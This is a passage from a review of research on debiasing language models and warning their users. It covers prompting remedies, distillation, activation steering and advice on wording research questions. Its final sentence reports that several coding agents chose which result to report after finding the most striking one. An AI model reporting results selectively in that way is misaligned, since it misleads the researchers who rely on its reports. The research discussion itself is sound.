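Kraishan tried a one-line instruction against anchoring, which told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The average bias score fell by 0.015, which is less than a tenth of its original size and about a seventh of one step on an 11-point scale. The score fell on all five vignettes, but the result was not quite significant (p = .057), and DeepSeek-V3's score rose. Even if the instruction did nothing, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all five vignette scores moving in the same direction (2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625), so a simple count of rises and falls could not have met the usual 5% threshold.

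Leaving the number out of a question may work better than asking a model to ignore it. Knipper and colleagues advise replacing "Do I need more than X of Y?" with "How much Y should I get?" and describing the situation in more detail. In their 2025 tests of 45 models, more detailed prompts reduced most of the eight biases, by up to 14.9%, but made one stronger.

General appeals to good reasoning have had mixed results. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made most models' summaries overgeneralise more often. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, gave modestly more rational answers when told to think like a rational investor who follows the standard economic theory of choice. Versions of this instruction that added useful information did not reduce the biases.

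A remedy's effect can also depend on the kind of bias. Huang and colleagues gave debiasing prompts to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The prompts made the models less likely to choose the first option in a list, improving a measure of independence from position by 40.5%. But accuracy on judgement tasks, such as those involving anchoring, fell by 4.4%. An option's position carries no useful information, so a model can safely ignore it, but a model told to distrust a mental shortcut may discard relevant information too.

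Another idea from psychology is to ask for several estimates, because people can often improve a guess by making another and averaging the two. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates with a weight for each, then calculated the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, and their weighted average was 1.925%, almost the same as its direct answer of 2%.

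The first stage of Jhang's study also included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of 45 planned tests, only one showed an effect larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance, an increase in error by the open model gpt-oss-120b. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 percentage points. Using the weights to average the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.07 points, so the request caused the harm, not the averaging. Telling models to work through a short calculation brought their errors close to the minimum, which fits earlier evidence that working step by step helps when the answer can be calculated.

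### Asking "could you be wrong?"

A user can also question an answer after receiving it. In *Could you be wrong?*, Hills (2025) tested the title question as a follow-up, mainly on ChatGPT-4o in July 2025. The case closest to scientific work concerned choice overload, the popular finding that people struggle to choose when they have too many options. ChatGPT explained the effect, gave evidence for it and suggested how to avoid it, but did not mention that an analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of nearly zero. When Hills asked "could you be wrong?", it raised the controversy over the effect.

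The omission resembles availability bias, since researchers and journalists have repeated the original finding far more often than the later doubts. The model had evidently learned about the doubts but mentioned them only when asked. In another case, ChatGPT answered a multiple-choice question about an invented disease as if the disease were real, then said after the follow-up that it appeared to be fictional.

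Hills ran each of the three cases more than ten times with consistent results, and found similar results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But the paper is a demonstration and does not measure how often the question helps. All three cases began with a flawed answer, so a model that admits to possible mistakes whenever asked would look just as good. A proper test would also put the question to models whose first answers were correct and complete, and count how often they raised false doubts.

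### Changing the model itself

An instruction works only if someone remembers to include it. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried to build the effect of Think-in-Opposites into Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B through distillation, a form of fine-tuning:

1. A "teacher" model played 1,600 number games with the Think-in-Opposites instruction.
2. The researchers recorded its reasoning and its choice in each of the 45 tests per game, which gave 72,000 training examples.
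3. They replaced the instruction in those examples with the standard prompt.
4. They trained a "student" model to produce the same reasoning and choices from the standard prompt.

The final games used different rules from the training games. When a model learned from its own outputs, its success rate without the instruction rose to about what it had been with the instruction. The largest gain came when Qwen3-8B learned from Qwen3-32B, which almost tripled the smaller model's success rate from 21%. Some of that gain came from the more capable teacher, since Qwen3-8B also improved when the larger model had played with the standard prompt.

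The training also helped with other tasks, though less consistently. Both models improved at the blicket game, but less than when the researchers gave them the instruction instead. The team then tested the models on difficult competition math problems. If a model's answer was wrong, the researchers told it so and let it try again up to five times. The table shows the share of problems each model eventually solved.

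| Mathematics test | Qwen3-8B, before → after training | Qwen3-32B, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 33% → 60% | 73% → 80% |
| Beyond AIME | 30% → 40% | 52% → 54% |

Only the smaller model's gains were statistically significant. The mathematics experiment did not include a model trained on ordinary number games, so the gains may have come from extra practice at solving problems over many turns rather than from learning to look for counterexamples. The models also had the information that their first answer was wrong, which a scientist testing a new hypothesis usually lacks.

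Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adjusting its activations, the numbers it uses internally to represent a prompt. Huang and colleagues recorded activations for pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. They averaged the differences to find a direction associated with the bias, then adjusted the activations along that direction while the model answered. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama's performance on 25 other benchmarks barely changed, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points with the adjustment for judgement biases.

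Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, argue that no single steering strength suits every question, because one that is too weak for one question may overcorrect another. Their method combines several strengths in a mixture chosen for each prompt. They report that it consistently reduced the influence of leading questions, and that it matched or outperformed debates between several copies of a model while using much less computation. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so users of closed commercial chatbots cannot apply it themselves.

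### Warning people about errors

Even if the model stays biased, a warning might stop people from following it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute reused their simulated diagnosis task, in which a fictitious AI always mislabelled one type of tissue sample. They ran three experiments, with 175 students, 198 adults and 243 adults. In the first, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. The general warning in the later experiments was that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI mislabelled.

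| Experiment | Message | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The two figures in Experiment 1 give the same information, yet people made fewer errors when they read the error rate. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising that rate. However, the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, so the effect of wording is plausible but not established. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group that saw no figure, but only in the second half of the phase with the AI.

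The evidence for a general warning is also mixed. In Experiment 2, people who read it made significantly fewer errors overall. In Experiment 3, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. After the AI was removed, people who had used it without a warning made significantly more errors than those who had never used it, while people who had read the warning did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced carry-over. But the groups with and without a warning did not differ significantly, so this experiment alone does not show that the warning reduced it. In all three experiments, though, people who had read a warning made fewer errors after the AI was removed than those who had not.

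The warnings had no detectable effect on whether people extended the AI's error to new cases. In Experiment 2, when samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, people sorted them in the direction of the AI's bias 59% of the time with a warning and 66% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Warnings could also make people reject good advice. In Experiment 1, the warnings did not noticeably increase errors on samples the AI labelled correctly. But Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model after reading that it might be biased. Warnings may also have less effect on people who have used a fluent chatbot daily for months than they had in these short experiments.

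### Rewording a research question

Suppose a nutrition researcher suspects that small doses of MSG, a flavour enhancer, cause headaches. She might ask a chatbot, "Why do small doses of MSG cause headaches?" Kim and Torr use similar questions to show how such wording can steer an answer towards alleged harms and away from the scientific consensus that MSG is safe. The researcher could instead ask three questions, which have different amounts of evidence behind them:

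| Purpose | Question | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the assumption | "What does current research conclude about whether small doses of MSG cause headaches?" | Experimental: Kim and Torr found that the slant of a question changed how accurately models answered |
| Find contrary evidence | "What is the strongest evidence against this link, including trials that found no effect?" | Demonstration only: a similar follow-up by Hills brought out missing evidence |
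| Design a test | "Which experiment would give a different result if MSG did not cause headaches?" | Experimental in games with numbers and objects, from Jhaveri and colleagues; inferred for real research |

A question can lean one way without assuming the answer. For example, "Has MSG been proven harmful?" mentions only harm, and Kim and Torr do not treat it as completely neutral. The researcher should also avoid overcorrecting when she asks for contrary evidence, because a request for brutal criticism worked badly in Balani and Panda's experiment. Asking for the strongest evidence on both sides may be safer, but this is an inference from their result.

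Starting a new conversation for each question might also help, since GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved towards the position of whatever essay was already in the conversation. This is also an inference, because the essay experiments did not test this remedy.

The third question matters most when the model proposes a test that would succeed whether or not the hypothesis is true. It might suggest giving MSG to 100 people who say it gives them headaches, and counting how many get one. If 30 do, the result fits the hypothesis that MSG causes headaches, but expecting a headache can bring one on, so the count might have been 30 even if MSG were harmless. The test has the same weakness as trying 4-6-8 when the guess is "increasing by two" and the true rule is "increasing numbers".

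A better experiment would give each person a capsule of MSG on one day and an identical-looking capsule without it on another, in random order and without revealing which was which. If MSG causes headaches in these people, they should have clearly more on the MSG days. If 30 people had a headache after MSG and 29 after the other capsule, the prediction would have failed. Before she sees the data, the researcher should write down what difference would count as support, because several coding agents chose which result to report after finding the most striking one.
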